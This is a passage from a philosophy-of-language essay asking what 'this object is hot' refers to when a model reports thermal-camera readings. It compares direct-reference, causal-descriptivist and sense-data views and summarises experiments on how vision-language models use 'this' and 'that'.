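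**Perception of the object.** Siegel agrees about which keys "these" refers to but gives a different reason. The speaker can feel the keys in her hand, so she also intends to refer to *those* keys. Her two intentions conflict, and the one based on her current perception determines the referent. Siegel argues that this holds in basic cases of demonstrative reference, where the speaker perceives the object, intends to refer to it with the demonstrative, and has that intention because of the perception.

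Having an object in view isn't enough for anchoring. Siegel imagines someone who looks straight at their keys without recognising them, points behind themselves, where they believe the keys are, and says "these are my keys". They see the keys and intend to refer to them, but seeing them plays no part in the intention. She also considers a chameleon that looks exactly like the surfaces around it. Even if a person sees the chameleon in some sense, they can't single it out as "that", because nothing they see distinguishes it from its background.

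Objects in thermal images often blend into their surroundings, as chameleons do. Under the idealised law for the test cases, an object at room temperature gives the same reading as the room whatever its emissivity, so a cool jug in an equally cool kitchen doesn't show up. A system with only the thermal image has no basis for forming "this jug is cold", though one that also had an ordinary photograph could distinguish the jug by its colour and outline. A single number such as "29" doesn't distinguish any object from its surroundings. So a model that receives readings as text fails Siegel's first condition, regardless of intentions, unless the sensor's wiring counts as perception.

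In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that demonstrative thought depends on a continuing flow of information from the object. The thinker must also be able to use that information to locate the object, because otherwise they don't know which thing they are thinking about. A live camera feed could supply the information, since its input changes as the kettle cools. To locate the kettle, the system would need to steer towards it, reach for it or at least mark its place in the scene. A robot arm can literally reach for it. A chatbot that receives one reading in its prompt has no continuing link to the kettle, even though the kettle caused the reading, so on Evans's account it is poorly placed to refer to the kettle as "this".

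John Campbell holds that perceptual attention fixes what a word like "this" or "that" refers to by highlighting an object in conscious experience. *Demonstration and Communication* extends his view to conversations. Someone alone in a garden thinks "that's a fat slug". When a friend arrives, the first person points at the slug, looking back and forth between it and the friend. The friend follows the gesture until both know where the slug is relative to each of them. "That" then refers to the thing at the place they have worked out together.

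Critics object that two things can be in one place. The kettle and its front surface are a mild example, and the essay gives another in which two slugs are wound together so that they look like one animal. The essay answers that the speakers agree on a location well enough to keep talking, and can discover later that there were two slugs. A user and a model could likewise agree on "this object" and later find that the handle is much cooler than the body.

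In a transformer, the usual kind of network in a language model, "attention" is the operation that sets how much each part of the input affects the others. It might help a model single out a region of an image, but its name is not evidence that the model highlights anything in experience.

**Tracking without concepts.** Raftopoulos and Müller think that earlier processes, of which the perceiver isn't aware, fix what "this" refers to. They distinguish individuating an object (picking it out as one thing that persists) from identifying it as a house or a kettle. On the theory they adopt, the visual system opens an "object file" for each thing it picks out and maintains the file mostly by tracking the thing's location and movement. Two identical red squares get two files because they are in different places.

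The evidence comes from an experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm (1988). Participants watched identical moving shapes, some of which the experimenters had briefly marked as targets, and could follow the targets after the marks disappeared. Since every item looked the same, they must have relied on position and movement. Raftopoulos and Müller add eye fixation as a second mechanism. Within about a third of a second, the eyes settle on a part of the scene, and the brain's next computations are about that part, much as if a finger were pointing at it.

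On this account, a machine needs comparatively little to refer to an object as "this": a camera that stays on the object, software that separates the object from other things and follows it as it moves, and a connection from the object to the word. Many tracking programs meet the first two requirements.

Raftopoulos and Müller accept direct reference only in part. They think a demonstrative also has a sense, which they take to be the causal route from the object, not a description of it. Kaplan's followers can still use their account of how the object gets selected, because it doesn't depend on demonstratives having a sense.

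### Whether the speaker must be conscious

If demonstrative reference requires a conscious speaker, the direct view may not apply to language models. There is no consensus on whether any model has conscious attention or real intentions, and many philosophers would say none does.

Raftopoulos and Müller argue that a causal process, rather than consciousness, connects "that" to the world. The process runs from the object upwards, before concepts or awareness come in. They read Campbell as explaining a concept's reference by relating the concept to the content of a conscious experience. But an experience also represents the world, so the same question arises about what connects the experience to the object. In their view, only something that isn't itself a representation in need of interpretation can stop this regress.

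The argument supports only a claim about the connection between the visual system and the slug. A defender of Campbell can agree that unconscious tracking provides this connection and still insist that a *person* refers to the slug only when they are aware of it and so know which thing they mean. The tracking experiment shows that features such as colour aren't necessary for picking out an object. But its participants were conscious people who could say which shapes they were following, so it doesn't show that a tracking system can refer when it isn't part of a conscious being.

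The dispute is then about whether a report needs a speaker who knows what it is about. That requirement seems too strong for a report to be true or false, since Luke could say something false about Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But the name Luke used already had a referent, while "this" has to get one from the occasion on which it is used.

A user can often supply the referent, for example by mentioning a freshly boiled kettle in a chat, or by drawing a box round a kettle in a thermal image and asking "is this hot?" The user consciously attends to the kettle and intends to refer to it, and the model's answer can then refer to the same kettle. *Demonstration and Communication* supports this, because it treats reference in conversation as something that two parties establish between them. But it also requires both parties to know which object they are discussing, and a model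 may have picked out the wrong one.

Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens with simple descriptions. They gave nine versions of three open models transcripts of a game in which one person describes one of three colour patches and another has to find it. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, chose the right patch 87.5% of the time, against 90.0% for the people in the original games. When each item was a three-by-three grid of colours, the model's score fell to 66.5% and people's rose to 92.7%. All the models tended to take words such as "right" as giving a grid's position, even when the speaker meant a position within the grid. The people, unlike the models, could also ask questions. The game didn't involve interpreting "this", but a model that picks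 the wrong grid a third of the time could easily measure the wrong pan.

Then the user's question selects one pan and the sensor data come from another, a conflict like the one over the keys. We can apply the officemate's test and ask which correction would make sense. "No, this one is cold, you measured the other" would make sense, so the model's report seems to be about the user's pan, and false.

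With no user present, the tracking system has to fix what "this" refers to. For example, a robot patrolling a warehouse at night might lock its camera on a battery and output "this object is hot". The tracker can fix the referent only if the reading that leads to "hot" comes from the tracked battery, and if the report would be about the next battery were the tracker to move there. If the language model writes "this object" because reports usually start that way, while the tracker runs separately, the tracker does not fix what the phrase refers to.

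Siegel limits her account to speakers who perceive and intend, and accepts that something else may fix the referent in other uses. So a model's "this" could still have a referent even if the model doesn't meet her conditions, but a defender of the direct view has to explain what takes the place of the perceptual intention. For a bare number in a prompt, there is often no good candidate.

### Experiments on "this" and "that"

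Several groups have tested whether models use demonstratives as people do. The most informative test is in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A boy and a girl are on opposite sides of a table, with four identical objects between them. The participant plays one of them, the speaker. Either the speaker or the listener is looking at an object, which shows a preference for it. The participant then chooses among four messages, which combine "I prefer" or "you prefer" with "this one" or "that one". Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

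People chose correctly 83.0% of the time. The best of seven multimodal models, GPT-4o, reached 70.2%, and the four smallest scored close to chance. Both people and models did better with other words. People scored 99.8% with names of objects, and most models came close to that. With "mine" and "yours", people scored 93.4% and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 85.7%.

To make the picture clear to the models, Dong and colleagues described in words the speech bubble and line of gaze that people saw, put a green square around the target, and stated which character it was close to. When asked directly whether the object was close to them as the speaker, all seven models answered correctly at least 91% of the time, and four always did. That fact should decide between "this" and "that", yet the models still often chose the wrong word. Oddly, GPT-4o did worst on this control and best on the demonstratives.

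Further changes to the task suggest that the models depended mostly on the text. Putting green squares around all four objects, so that the squares no longer singled out the target, made little difference as long as the prompt still stated which character the target was near. Removing that statement but keeping the single square clearly hurt only GPT-4o, while removing both cues hurt performance much more. GPT-4o's score also depended on the wording of the prompt, falling from 70.2% to 63.3%, 53.0% and 47.5% with three alternatives. None of the three states which character the object is near, which may account for much of the fall. Instructions to reason step by step brought performance on "mine" and "yours" close to the human level but improved "this" and "that" only slightly, mainly by correcting errors with "I" and "you".

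Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, varied distance instead. They rendered 60 images of a disc on a desk at 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres and asked four open models to describe the shape on the disc in three words, such as "this red circle". They compared the probabilities the models gave to "this" and "that" with the choices of people who had done a similar task with real discs. In Japanese, people moved from *kono* (near the speaker) to *sono* (in between, or near the listener) to *ano* (far from both) as the disc got further away. One model preferred *kono* at every distance, and the other three always preferred *sono*.

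The English results were less uniform. Qwen3-VL 8B came closer to the human pattern overall than an even split between "this" and "that" would, though not at the shortest distance. The other three models did worse than an even split. The samples were small because Watanabe and colleagues counted only answers with the right colour and shape, which left 34 to 50 of the 60 images in English and as few as 12 in Japanese. They also used a single prompt.

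Two related studies by Yu Wang, Emmanuele Chersoni and Chu-Ren Huang put the model in the position of the listener. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* uses only text to describe two people facing each other. One says something like "take this cup", and the question is where items remain after the listener has done so. The possible answers are near one person, near the other, in the middle and "all of the above", and respondents can choose more than one. The 320 human participants, half of them English speakers and half Chinese, almost never chose "all of the above", which would mean that the request had emptied none of the places. On the English questions whose only cue was "this" or "that", GPT-5.1 chose it in 20% to 46% of answers, depending on the condition, and Qwen3 Max in 76% to 84%.

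When the other person was speaking, roughly a third of English speakers interpreted "this" and "that" from their own side of the table. Chinese speakers easily switched to the speaker's side but split almost evenly over which object "that" meant. Because people disagreed, the study has no answer key and compares only how answers are distributed. The disagreement also supports Kaplan, since even fluent speakers who know the rule for "that" are unsure what it refers to without a gesture or gaze to go on.

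Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *This One or That One?*, gave multimodal models questions of this type and reported accuracies of about 1.83% in English and 2.33% in Chinese on those that required a change of perspective. These figures aren't directly comparable to Dong and colleagues' 70.2%, because the questions come in pairs about one scene, and if a model must get both right, its score can be far lower than on single questions. A score near zero may also mean that the model consistently answers from the wrong side of the table rather than guessing.

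The studies give fairly good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 often choose between "this" and "that" differently from people, even when they have the relevant distance. Newer models may do better. But a speaker can choose the wrong word and still refer to the object. In Dong and colleagues' task, the experimenters marked the object with a green square before the model produced a word, and Watanabe and colleagues' images contained only one disc. Someone who says "that one is hot" of a hot kettle right beside them has chosen an odd word but has still said something true of the kettle. People made the wrong choice in 17% of Dong and colleagues' trials, and nobody concludes that they failed to refer to anything in those trials.

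The results bear more closely on character. A model that ignores distance hasn't fully learned the rule for "this", and one could argue that its "this" isn't quite the English word. I don't think the results show much about the kettle case, since distance matters little when there is only one candidate. To get evidence about reference, an experimenter could show a system two identical kettles, let it track one, swap their positions in view and heat only one. If "this object is hot" followed the tracked kettle through the swap, rather than the location or the brightest patch, that would be some evidence that tracking determines what the word refers to.

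### The four cases

On the direct view, "this object is not hot" is false in the shiny kettle case, as long as something has selected the kettle. The low reading makes the model's mistake excusable, but the sentence is still about the kettle.

When the kettle is swapped, the content of the report changes even though the model's input and words stay the same, and the report's truth can change too. Kaplan's distinction between character and content explains why the two reports still seem alike. They have the same character, and their content differs only because the context does.

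The accounts of what fixes the object agree about this case if the model simply looks again, since the camera, the current perception and the information link all lead to the new kettle. They can disagree if the system remembers. A tracker that follows things by position may keep the same object file open when someone swaps the kettles between two frames. If it then outputs "this object is still not hot", the file combines information from both kettles. Under Siegel's rule that current perception takes priority, "this object" would refer to the new kettle, so "still" would be wrong about its history.

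The **reflected stove** is a difficult case because "this" could refer to the pan or to the hob reflected in it. If it refers to the pan, "this object is hot" is false, because the pan is at 20 °C. But people can refer to things by way of their reflections. In another of Perry's examples, a shopper sees herself in a supermarket mirror without recognising herself and says "she is the messy shopper". She is referring to herself, not to the mirror. The model may likewise be referring to the hob.

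What "this" refers to depends on what the system has singled out. The shopper sees a person in the mirror, with a face and a body. If the polished side of the pan showed a recognisable hob, and the software tracked that image, "this" could refer to the hob and the report would be true. Usually the report is about the pan, because a user has asked about it or the software follows its outline and assigns the glow to it. If the model gets only the number 215 and nobody has asked anything, only the camera's direction is left to determine the object. That direction leads first to the pan and then, by reflection, to the hob, so the direct view doesn't settle which one "this" refers to. This isn't a failure of Kaplan's theory, which was never meant to identify the object by itself, but it does mean that saying "this" refers directly leaves open which object it refers to.

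In the **injected reading**, nothing is in front of the camera, so the rule for "this" picks out no object. Siegel describes hallucination in the same way, as a case where the speaker falsely presupposes that there is a distinct thing to refer to. The sentence keeps its character, so it is still meaningful English, but its content has a gap where the object should be. On the direct view, the sentence could be either false or neither true nor false. The second option seems more natural, because calling the sentence false makes "this object is not hot" awkward, since that would have to be either true with no object or false along with the sentence it denies.

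The direct view implies that the same words, output from the same internal state, can be about a kettle on one occasion and about no object on another. Some people take this as a reason to look for a content that both occasions share, such as a description of the reading's cause. The direct theorist replies that the occasions already share the character of "this" and the input, which is enough to explain why neither the model nor its reader detects the difference.

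## The view that "this" means "whatever caused this reading"

Causal descriptivism gives a report the same kind of content whether or not there is an object in front of the sensor. On this view, "this object is hot" says that exactly one thing is causing this reading in the right way, and that this thing is hot. Let $r$ be the reading, let $C(x,r)$ mean that $x$ is causing $r$ in the right way, and let $H(x)$ mean that $x$ is hot. The sentence then says:

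$$\exists x\,\big[\,C(x,r)\;\wedge\;\forall y\,(C(y,r)\rightarrow y=x)\;\wedge\;H(x)\,\big]$$

The formula follows Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases such as "the king of France". On this analysis, the sentence means that exactly one thing is causing the reading and that thing is hot. Unlike the content Kaplan gives the same sentence, this content doesn't include the kettle itself, which affects the truth of the sentence only because it happens to fit the description.

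### Where the view comes from

John Searle gave a similar analysis of seeing in *Intentionality* (1983). Jafarov (2015), in *Searle on the Intentional Content of Visual Experiences*, quotes his example of someone looking at a yellow station wagon. For Searle, the content of their experience is that there is a yellow station wagon there, and that its being there is causing this very experience.

Searle's causal clause gives a plausible result in a case of Paul Grice's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* retells with cubes. You seem to see a red cube in front of you, but you are looking into a mirror at an orange cube behind you, which strange lighting makes look red. A red cube that you can't see happens to be behind the mirror, exactly where the orange one appears to be. If your experience conveyed only that there is a red cube at that spot, it would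 be accurate, which seems wrong. On Searle's account it is inaccurate because the red cube isn't causing it, and the account doesn't require either cube to be part of the content.

PhilPapers' *The Causal Theory of Perception* summarises a weaker claim than Searle's, that a person sees an object only if the object causes their experience. Someone can accept this and still deny Searle's claim that experiences convey something about their causes.

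The other source of the view is a debate about names. On the causal theory, a name's history of use fixes its referent. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, describes how to restate this theory as a description. A speaker's term "beech tree" might get its referent partly from the claim that beech trees are the source, in such-and-such a way, of that speaker's uses of the term. Lewis held that a description of the causal link gives the right referent whenever the causal theory does. He preferred the descriptive version because the causal theory sometimes fails, and because causal descriptions combine easily with other kinds. Kroon's *Causal descriptivism* (1987) is another standard reference for the position, and Raatikainen lists Kroon among the critics of the causal theory.

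### What the view explains

A speaker can misidentify an object and still say something about it. Suppose an engineer labels a video feed "kettle", and someone later knocks the camera towards a toaster. If the model then outputs "this object is hot", on the causal view the sentence is about the toaster despite the wrong label, because the toaster is causing the reading.

The description also works when the speaker knows very little. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, discusses Tyler Burge's example of someone who sees a man approaching through fog and believes that the man is wearing a red cap. They can't see him well enough to describe him uniquely, so the belief seems to be about him without relying on a description. Searle answered that they do have a description, namely the man there who is causing this experience. A system that has only a blurred bright patch in a thermal image knows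 about as little, and Searle's answer would let it describe the object as whatever is causing this reading.

This view also makes it easier to describe the robot whose camera and gripper led to opposite reports about a single kettle. One report is about whatever caused the camera's reading, and the other is about whatever caused the gripper's. The reports still can't both be true, but showing this requires the further fact that the same kettle caused both readings. The software doesn't record that fact, so it fails to detect the conflict, as we would expect.

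Russell's analysis has its clearest advantage when the reading is injected. The direct view left a gap in the report's content there, but on Russell's analysis both the report and its denial express complete thoughts. "This object is not hot" can deny the whole formula, which makes it true, because no object is causing the reading. It can also mean that exactly one thing is causing the reading and that this thing is not hot, which is false.

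On the causal view, "this object is hot" uses the reading to identify the object and then describes the object, so it is an object report. Similarly, "the person who wrote this letter is tall" mentions a letter, but whether it is true depends on the person's height. If a cold object causes a high reading, "this object is hot" is false even though "the sensor reads hot" is true.

For this to work, the description has to find the object before the word "hot" is applied to it. Searle's station wagon formula combines these steps, since the cause of the experience is the whole fact that there is a yellow station wagon there. *The Causal Self‐Referential Theory of Perception Revisited* (2013) objects that Searle therefore can't distinguish an illusion, in which a real thing looks different from how it is, from a hallucination, in which there is no such thing. In both cases, the fact that should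 have caused the experience doesn't exist. Kissine finds a related tension in Searle's treatment of the man in the fog, because the red cap is supposed to play no part in identifying the man. The formula for the kettle avoids the problem by separating $C$ and $H$. If something is causing the reading but isn't hot, the report is like an illusion. If nothing is causing the reading, the report is like a hallucination.

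### Which of the many causes

The difficulty with this view is that a reading never has just one cause. In the shiny-kettle case, only about 21% of the radiation comes from the kettle. The causes also form a chain, from the person who switched the kettle on to the voltage in the detector, so the distality problem recurs in the description itself. If $C(x,r)$ meant only that $x$ helps to cause $r$, the "exactly one thing" condition would fail for every reading, and every report would therefore be false.

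The kettle, walls, cupboards and air together account for all the radiation, but Lewis gives a reason not to treat that combination as the referent. He thinks some things are better suited to be referents than others because their boundaries follow real differences in nature. His example of a poor candidate is the sum of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He proposed this to answer a much more general puzzle, but it does favour the kettle over the kettle plus the room. It doesn't help us choose between a pan and a hob, since both are good candidates.

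So the view depends mostly on what "in the right way" means, and the phrase can be defined in at least three ways.

The simplest rule is to choose the largest source of radiation as the cause. This gives the wrong answer for the shiny kettle, because the report would be about the room.

A better idea is that "this" means whatever makes the reading differ from the background. If the kettle had been at 20 °C like everything else, the camera would have read 20 °C. The kettle's heat therefore accounts for all nine degrees by which the reading exceeds room temperature, although the room supplies most of the radiation. This fits how people use thermal images, since they look for what stands out. But a jug at room temperature makes no difference to the reading, so "this" in "this jug is not hot" would refer to nothing, when it ought to refer to the jug.

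What counts as the cause of a reading can also depend on the comparison. In the reflected-stove case, switching off the hob and letting it cool to 20 °C would lower the reading from 215 °C to 20 °C, which suggests that the hob is the cause. But replacing the polished pan with an enamelled one at the same temperature, with an emissivity of 0.95, would lower the reading to about 44 °C. The pan's polish therefore makes a difference of about 170 degrees, and someone who wants to know why this pan reads so much higher than the one next to it should be told about the polish.

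The last option adds a location to the causal description. In Searle's formula, the station wagon is *there*, and Lewis expected causal descriptions to mix with other kinds. If "this object" means the thing that is where the camera is aimed and is helping to cause the reading, it picks out the kettle and the pan. But much of the selection then depends on the camera's aim, as it did on the direct view, and the causal clause adds rather little.

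Lewis allows that two candidates may fit a description equally well. The word then refers equally to both, as "mass" may have done in Newton's physics, and he regards this mild indeterminacy as a fact of life. It usually does no harm when the candidates are similar. Here, though, the pan is at 20 °C and the hob at 227 °C, so whether the sentence is true depends on which one the word refers to.

Direct theorists also have trouble saying whether the report refers to the pan or the hob, so this objection alone doesn't favour their view. But they can leave the answer to facts about the situation that the speaker has never considered. Causal descriptivists hold that the condition for picking out the right cause is part of what the speaker means, and few people who call a kettle hot could say which causal route is the right one.

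### Whether a simple perceiver could mean this

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge, David Armstrong and Matthew Soteriou object that the content Searle attributes to experience is too sophisticated. Many animals can presumably see a particular object without being able to represent their own experiences or the causal relation between an experience and an object. Burge adds that causal relations of this kind aren't part of what seeing is like. The same problem arises for words, since a two-year-old who touches a radiator and says "hot!" probably isn't thinking about the sensation in their hand and what caused it.

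The encyclopedia lists three replies. The first is that representing an experience and its cause may take less sophistication than the critics suppose. The second is that simple and sophisticated creatures may have experiences with different contents. The third is that causation may be part of what seeing is like, which Searle tried to show by comparing seeing something with imagining it. He kept this view in his later book *Seeing Things as They Are*, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, which quotes him as holding that we experience a feature as caused by its object.

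Searle also gave a more modest answer, which Jafarov quotes, that an experience doesn't contain a representation of itself, in words or otherwise, but only figures in the conditions that must hold for it to be accurate. This makes the toddler's case much easier to explain, but it concedes a good deal. Fukui (1999), in *Perception, Intentionality and Self-Reference*, argues that Searle confused what an experience represents with the conditions for its accuracy, and that we can explain the role of causation without his kind of self-reference. Jafarov moves the causal element to what he calls the psychological mode, which makes a state a case of seeing rather than remembering or wanting. If the causal condition applies to the perceiver without being part of what they think, it works like a rule for finding the object, which is close to what Kaplan called character. A direct theorist could accept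 such a rule.

The objection is therefore quite strong against the claim that everyone who says "this is hot" means something about causes, but weaker against the claim that some speakers do. An engineer looking at an odd thermal image may well think "whatever is causing that reading is hot", and may express that thought by saying "that's hot".

### Other possible situations

Suppose the model says of kettle A that "this object is hot". It seems that what it said would still have been true if nobody had installed the camera, because the water would have boiled anyway. On the formula as it stands, it would not have been true, because without a camera there would be no reading and so nothing causing it. Kissine makes this point about the man in the fog, who is still approaching in many possible worlds where there is no perceiver.

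The standard reply adds "actually" to the description, so that "this object" means "the thing that is actually causing this reading". The description then picks out kettle A in every situation, including those where no one takes a reading. Philosophers call this step rigidification. Lewis allows it, and Nelson (2002), in *Descriptivism Defended*, defends a rigidified causal descriptivism about names against objections by Scott Soames.

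Lewis adds that when people attach the same word to the same thing by different descriptions, rigidification also ensures that nothing they say with it is true as one means it and false as the other does. For example, a model may report "this object is hot" based on its camera, and a cook who has just touched the kettle may answer "yes, it is". The model's description mentions a reading and the cook's mentions a sensation, but because both are tied to the actual cause, the two sentences are true in exactly the same situations.

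This reply succeeds, but when "this" refers to the same object on both the causal view and the direct view, the two views differ only about what the speaker has in mind.

### "This reading" contains a "this"

The analysis explains "this object" in terms of "this reading", which also contains a demonstrative. If "this reading" means "the reading that is causing this internal state", then "this internal state" must be explained in the same way, and the explanation never ends.

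Lewis argues more generally that something other than description must fix what at least some of our words refer to. He calls it local descriptivism when we introduce a few new words by describing their referents in old ones. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, but only because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to things. If we try to fix the referents of all our words at once by requiring that our total theory come out true, almost any theory will pass, since there is nearly always some way of assigning things to its words that makes it true.

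A causal descriptivist can say that "this reading" refers to the reading directly, without a further description. Russell similarly thought that "this" refers directly to sense-data, his term for the items we are immediately aware of in perception, and that we refer to ordinary people and objects by description.

Direct reference to a reading, like direct reference to a kettle, depends on a causal connection that the speaker may be unable to check. If a prompt holds a log of twenty readings, "this reading" is presumably the one that led the model to output "hot". Which reading did so is a fact about how the program computed its output, and the model may have no description that captures it. If two cameras both supply "29", someone can also swap their inputs without changing the model's words. Someone who accepts direct reference to the reading therefore needs a reason to reject it for the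 kettle.

The best reason for this view is that a perceptual report, by definition, always has a sensor reading behind it, even when there is no object. The view doesn't help with a text-only model that outputs "this object is hot" after an empty prompt, because "this reading" has no referent either, so the content still has a gap.

### What a model would need

Burge's worry about sophistication takes a different form with language models. Unlike a toddler, a model has the words "cause" and "reading" and can write fluently about both, but it is uncertain whether they have anything to do with its use of "this".

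Three things seem necessary for a model's report to have the causal content. Its words for causes and readings must refer to causes and readings, perhaps because the model inherited them from people who used them that way. Something must connect "this reading" to one particular input. And the description must affect the model's output. If the model learns that the figure of 215 °C came from a hob reflected in the pan, it should stop calling the pan hot, or make clear that it means the hob. A program that prints "this object is hot" for every figure above 50, whatever else it receives, doesn't use the description, though the engineer who wrote the program may have had it in mind.

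An engineer could try to supply the content in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's messages. It might read: "You receive temperatures from a thermal camera above the stove. 'This object' means whatever caused the latest reading." The second sentence defines "this object" by its causal role, as Lewis's detective defines his terms, so it can work if the other words in it already refer. The engineer could even settle the dispute about which kind of causing counts by adding "ignore reflections" or "report the hottest source, reflected or not".

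A prompt with only the first sentence would give the model the information to build a description, but it wouldn't make "this object" mean that description, just as a user's knowledge of thermometers doesn't change the meaning of "she has a fever".

No prompt can supply the causal link itself. If someone unplugs the camera, the prompt still describes a working one. Lewis drew a similar distinction in his reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any causal condition on reference is just more theory, and so more words to interpret. Lewis answered that our words have to meet the condition, not just state it. Similarly, the wiring and the kettle determine whether anything meets the condition that a system prompt states.

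Users rarely see the system prompt, so they will take "this object is hot" as ordinary English. If the engineer's definition makes the sentence true of the hob but the user thinks it is about the pan, the definition has made the report misleading.

### The four cases

The verdicts depend on how we define "in the right way". The table lists them for the sentence "this object is hot", where "hot" means above 50 °C and the replacement is the enamelled kettle.

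| Case | The largest source of radiation | What makes the reading differ from the background | The thing at the spot that helps to cause the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny kettle | room: false | kettle: true | kettle: true |
| Swapped kettle | new kettle: false | new kettle: false | new kettle: false |
| Reflected stove | hob: true | hob: true | pan: false |
| Injected reading | nothing: false | nothing: false | nothing: false |

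For the **shiny kettle**, the two more plausible versions agree with the direct view that the model's "this object is not hot" is false.

After the kettles are swapped, each report mentions its own reading, so the new report is about the new kettle even though the figure is still 29 °C. The causal and direct views can differ on what a report refers to if the software repeats a stored reading from before the swap. The old kettle caused that reading, though it may now be in a cupboard while the camera faces the new one. If the description said "is causing" instead of "caused", nothing would fit it.

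The sentence is false for the **injected reading** if the right way of causing a reading involves radiation reaching the detector, because nothing caused this reading that way. Without that restriction, the cause is the person who typed in the number, so "This object is hot" would be a claim about that person. It would still be false, but nobody would think the sentence meant that.

The views differ most in the reflected stove case. If "this object" means whatever is causing the high reading, it refers to the hob, and "this object is hot" is true. On the direct view, the sentence is usually about the pan, which makes it false.

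Suppose a cook asks whether a pan is safe to pick up, and the model answers "no, this object is hot" because its sensor is detecting heat from the hob. The cook touches the pan and says "no, it's cool", which corrects the model. It would be odd to reply that the model was right because "this object" meant the hob. So when a user has already picked out an object, the causal description gives the wrong referent unless it includes the object's location, and then it agrees with the direct view.

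A robot that patrols a building for fires is a better case for the causal view, because nobody has asked it about a pan. If it outputs "this object is hot" when its camera picks up a glow in polished metal, the useful interpretation is that something hot is causing the glow, and a guard who finds a hob left on will think the robot was right. The guard might also say that the robot detected something real but picked out the wrong object, which is how someone who holds the direct view would describe the case if the software had been tracking the pan.

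## The view that the report is about the sensor state or the data

Causal descriptivists use the reading to identify an object. On a simpler view, "this object is hot" is about the reading itself, which is the number or image that the model received. "This" refers to the reading, and "hot" means that the reading is high. The detector is a poor candidate for what "this" refers to, because it stays near room temperature whether it is pointed at a kettle or a wall, so "hot" would almost always be false of it.

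### Why the reading is a serious candidate

A model's words depend on the kettle only by way of its input. Let $x$ be the state of the object, $r$ the reading, $c$ everything else the model receives, such as the user's question, and $w$ the words it outputs. Then

$$P(w \mid x, r, c) = P(w \mid r, c)$$

Given the reading and the rest of the input, the kettle's temperature makes no further difference to the probability of any sentence. Statisticians say that $r$ and $c$ "screen off" $x$ from $w$. This is why the model's report doesn't change when someone swaps the kettles, and why it wouldn't change if someone removed the kettle and injected the same reading of 29.

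The reading is therefore a better guide than the object to when the model will output "hot". For example, the output of a program that says "hot" for every reading above 50 and "not hot" otherwise fits the reading in all four test cases, but fits the object only once, when the enamelled kettle is at 30 °C. The cases are deliberately awkward, and in ordinary use the object and the reading mostly agree. But when they disagree, the words follow the reading, and it is natural to think that a word is about whatever its use follows most closely.

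A reading is also always present, so on the data view a report always has something to refer to, and nobody has to decide whether it refers to the pan or the hob.

The trouble is that screening off doesn't stop at the reading. The causal chain continues inside the model, from the reading through the network's layers to the words:

$$x \to r \to h_1 \to \dots \to h_L \to w$$

The vector in the last layer, $h_L$, fixes the probabilities for the next token, so it screens off the reading just as the reading screens off the kettle. If words were about whatever their use follows most closely, "hot" would be about $h_L$, a list of numbers that neither the user nor the engineer has thought about. A defender of the data view therefore needs a reason to say that "hot" is about the reading rather than $h_L$. Bertrand Russell had such a reason in the case of human perception.

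### Russell on "this"

In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) used "This is white" to illustrate the simplest kind of fact. He was holding a piece of chalk, but he told his audience to think about what they saw when they looked at it, not about the chalk itself, so "this" named a sense-datum. He held that "this" is really a proper name only when a speaker uses it strictly, for an object of sense.

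Russell gives his reasons in a 1912 chapter, *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*. We are acquainted with a thing if we are directly aware of it, without any inference. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with its apparent colour and shape. They can doubt whether there is a table, but not whether they are having those sense-data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* makes the same point with an iPod, whose existence a person could doubt because they might be dreaming or hallucinating. Russell adds that we can understand a proposition only if it consists wholly of things we are acquainted with. A name puts its referent directly into the proposition, so it must name something the speaker is acquainted with. That rules out the table, because we know it only as "the physical object which causes such-and-such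 sense-data".

To apply this to a model, we would have to replace sense-data with readings, and the two aren't much alike. Russell thought nobody could doubt their own sense-data, but a model can easily get a reading wrong even when the number is in its input. Varol and colleagues' small models, for example, answered only about half of the yes/no questions correctly when the prompt contained raw measurements.

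A reading also lacks the quality being reported. The number 29 isn't warm, whereas Russell's patch of white is white. *A Theory of Sentience* (Clark 2000) adopts a distinction from Wilfrid Sellars. Words such as "red" and "cold" apply first of all to things we see and touch. To describe a sense impression of a red apple, we have to invent a counterpart property, red\*, and the similarities and differences among such properties mirror those among colours. Thermal readings have a counterpart property, hot\*, since 215 is further from 29 than 30 is, just as the corresponding temperatures are. On the data view, "this object is hot" means "this reading is hot\*", which changes the meaning of every important word in the sentence, and we have to start from hot things to explain what hot\* is.

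Russell accepted that a language built from such names would be largely private to one speaker, and he called it very inconvenient. He also didn't think ordinary speech worked that way. When we talk about Bismarck, we want to say something about the man himself. We know him only by description, but we can communicate because our different descriptions fit the same man. So for an ordinary use of "this object is hot", Russell's position is closer to causal descriptivism than to the data view.

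### Quine and Davidson

W. V. Quine wanted something more scientific than sense-data and chose the triggering of sensory receptors. He was interested in observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which people accept or reject according to the scene in front of them. According to Bergström's *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Quine gave each of these sentences a "stimulus meaning" for each speaker, which is a pair $\langle A, D\rangle$, where $A$ contains the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and $D$ those that would prompt dissent. A model could also have a stimulus meaning for a sentence. For the program with a threshold of 50, $A$ is every reading above 50 and $D$ is all the rest.

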